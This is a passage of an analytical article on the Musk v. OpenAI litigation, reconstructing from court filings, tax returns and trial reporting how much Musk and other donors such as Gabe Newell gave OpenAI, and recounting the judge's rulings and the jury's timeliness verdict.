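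OpenAI relied on Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund, a 2022 case in which a donor to a donor-advised fund lost a lawsuit over its fees. It also argued that if the gifts had created a charitable trust, its creators were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org. The amounts for each intermediary are blacked out in the public version of the motion.

Musk replied that he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. OpenAI answered that these were just its own public commitments, which apply to every donation it receives. It pointed out that its tax returns and audited accounts reported no gifts with donor-imposed restrictions, and that Musk had access to them and had not objected.

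The motion cites the Form 990 instructions only for their definition of a restriction on a gift, which must be more specific than the charity's general purposes. It takes the $133.2 million in total contributions from OpenAI's tax filings but doesn't cite the instructions for Schedule B. The returns show no restricted gifts, but this is fairly weak evidence about Musk's conditions because OpenAI filled in the returns itself.

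Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument about intermediaries. Pinkert had sued his own fund over fees, she wrote, whereas Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received his money. Musk had also kept the right to advise the funds on where to give, and had used it to support OpenAI. Neither side could identify an instance in which an intermediary had failed to pass on his money as directed. She added that a ruling for OpenAI would make many other charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

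The judge left several other questions for trial, including whether Musk had attached the two conditions and whether he had sued in time. Her decision on standing does not determine whose name belongs on Schedule B, because OpenAI could correctly list Fidelity as a contributor even if Musk had the right to sue over the same gift.

### The other donors

A court filing of undisputed facts lists what OpenAI received from people other than Musk from 2016 through 2020. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* reports that the second-largest donation on that list is $20,008,279 from Newell in 2018. OpenAI named him as a donor on its website that year but did not give an amount. In April 2018 he was also the only member of OpenAI's informal advisory board.

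Altman's testimony filled in some of the other names. The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* lists these major donors alongside Newell, without amounts:

- the Aphorism Foundation, Reid Hoffman's foundation
- Fidelity Charitable, which manages donor-advised funds
- the Good Ventures Foundation, associated with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz
- Amazon Web Services
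- Alameda Research, the cryptocurrency trading firm founded by Sam Bankman-Fried

Musk was one of Fidelity Charitable's clients, so some of that money may have been his.

If Musk gave $38 million, everyone else gave about $95.2 million, which fits OpenAI's 2024 statement. Newell's gift and Altman's forgiven loan account for $23.8 million of that, leaving about $71.4 million from the remaining donors.

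These totals may not include all the help OpenAI received. In 2016, Microsoft gave OpenAI a discount on computing in exchange for being named as a sponsor, according to the District Court. OpenAI's Schedule M for that year lists no such gift.

### Newell and the $20 million pledge

Newell was probably the unnamed donor who pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid in 2018. He gave in 2018, and his gift differs from the pledge by only $8,279. It made up 40% of OpenAI's contributions that year, so a second gift of that size is unlikely.

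The match is still an inference, because OpenAI's note about the pledge does not name the donor. The extra $8,279 could be a small separate gift, or it could partly reflect a change in share prices if Newell's donation included the $5,005,426 in securities that OpenAI reported that year.

### What Newell's gift reveals about Musk's

Newell's gift also helps explain the public support figures in OpenAI's 2020 return. The amounts that private donors gave above the cap of $2,666,795 each came to $41,040,826, and probably three donors were above it. If Altman and Newell were two of them, simple arithmetic gives the third donor's total:

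| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Combined excess | $41,040,826 |
| Add back the cap for three donors | + $8,000,385 |
| Subtract Altman's forgiven loan and interest | − $3,784,637 |
| Subtract Newell's gift | − $20,008,279 |
| Third donor's total | $25,248,295 |

The result is $25 million plus $248,295, the exact value Harris reported for the Tesla vehicles. The total also matches the $25.3 million Musk gave apart from rent. The return doesn't name the third donor, but a match to the dollar is very unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI seems to have counted Musk as the donor of five $5 million payments and the cars.

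This seems to conflict with OpenAI's argument in court that Musk had made no cash donations to it. Both positions can be correct, because tax law and trust law use different tests. OpenAI may have treated Musk, rather than the intermediary, as the donor for tax purposes because he had earmarked the money for OpenAI. Neither the public version of its motion nor the January ruling mentions the calculation.

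OpenAI must have changed its approach at some point, since its 2016 return counted the first $10 million from YC.org as public support. Musk's name may therefore appear on the complete Schedule B for a later year, even if the 2016 schedule lists only YC.org. The rent was evidently not counted as his contribution and probably came from the donor-advised funds, whose sponsors are public charities.

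The calculation also suggests that most or all of YC.org's second grant, whose original source was unclear, was Musk's money. YC.org's two grants to OpenAI total $26,028,500. Five payments of $5 million would leave $1,028,500, or about four months' rent. The evidence is weaker here because Musk switched to donor-advised funds once OpenAI had its tax exemption, and some of the quarterly payments may have gone through them.

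One problem with the calculation is that it allows no fourth private donor above the cap. Hoffman's foundation, Good Ventures, Amazon Web Services and Alameda Research would each have had to give less than about $2.7 million directly, unless OpenAI classified some of them as public supporters. The largest donation on the undisputed list, which was bigger than Newell's, must also have come from a donor that OpenAI counted as public, possibly a sponsor of donor-advised funds.

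### The payment records at trial

Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, took the jury through a summary of about 60 donations. Birchall testified that Musk had directed them and that he himself had helped carry out all of them, The Verge reports. The number is plausible, since five quarterly payments and 49 monthly rent payments would make 54.

Neither side seems to have relied on Schedule B to establish what Musk gave. The January ruling cites exhibits and Birchall's deposition, and the jury saw the summary of donations during his testimony. These records were more useful than the schedule because the dates of individual payments mattered.

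Musk's fraud claim concerned assurances from Altman and Brockman, beginning in September 2017, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI argued that he could not have relied on those assurances for most of his donations, because he had already stopped his quarterly payments in August. Altman testified that losing the payments left OpenAI in "a very tough position" with little cash.

Musk testified that he gave more than $10 million after receiving the assurances, according to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. The payment history supports that amount, but all of the money was for rent. He gave just under $10 million after leaving the board in February 2018, and several months of rent before then would bring the total above $10 million. OpenAI said it had not asked him for any contributions after he left.

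The agreed facts describe four Teslas as a gift to OpenAI. But Lopatto and Robertson (2026) report that when the judge asked Musk about the cars, he testified that he had bought them at full price and given them to individuals as a reward.

OpenAI said that Musk chose four employees and that they received the cars as bonuses, which may reconcile the two versions. The 2020 return also supports the view that the cars were a gift to OpenAI, since the third donor's total seems to include their value. That value should not be included if Musk gave the cars directly to the employees.

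### The damages claim and the verdict

For Musk's damages claim, his expert C. Paul Wazzan estimated that between $78.8 billion and $134.5 billion of OpenAI's and Microsoft's gains came from Musk's contributions, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, a digest of the court filings. The upper figure is about 3,500 times the $38 million Musk gave.

OpenAI (2026) told the court that Musk originally wanted its nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion. He later asked for the money to go to the nonprofit instead. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that he was seeking up to $134 billion for it by closing arguments.

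On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but that Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. OpenAI later wrote on its website that the court affirmed the verdict, and did not mention an appeal. Because the verdict was based on timing, it did not establish whether the $38 million figure was correct.

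### How the earlier estimates compare

At $38 million, Musk supplied about 29% of OpenAI's contributions through 2021. The table compares the earlier figures with that amount.

| Earlier figure | Amount | Compared with $38 million |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's tweet, March 2023 | About $100 million | More than 2.6 times as much |
| Musk on CNBC, May 2023 | About $50 million | $12 million too high |
| Harris, traced to Musk | About $15 million | About 40% of the total |
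| Harris, upper bound | $57.4 million | Correct, with $19.4 million to spare |
| Musk's pleaded total | About $44 million | $6 million too high |
| OpenAI, March 2024 | Less than $45 million | Correct |

Harris's upper bound held up well, and the money he could trace to Musk was a reasonable minimum. Each of Musk's own estimates was too high, though they became more accurate over time.

Newell's gift may explain why the upper bound on Musk's donations was so far above the real figure of $38 million. Harris's method could easily miss a gift from an individual. If he missed Newell's $20 million, the upper bound included it. Subtracting it lowers the bound from $57.4 million to $37.4 million, which is close to the real figure.

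The two figures are close, but an upper bound cannot be lower than the true amount, and this one is about $600,000 too low. Rounding might explain some of the shortfall, but any gifts from Amazon Web Services or Alameda Research that Harris also missed would widen it. He may therefore have credited some of Musk's money to other donors, most likely money from YC.org's second grant. If he attributed only $5 million of that grant to Musk and the other $11 million to someone else, his original upper bound was $11 million too low. Newell's gift would then still explain most of the gap, and gifts from the smaller donors Harris could not find could explain the rest.
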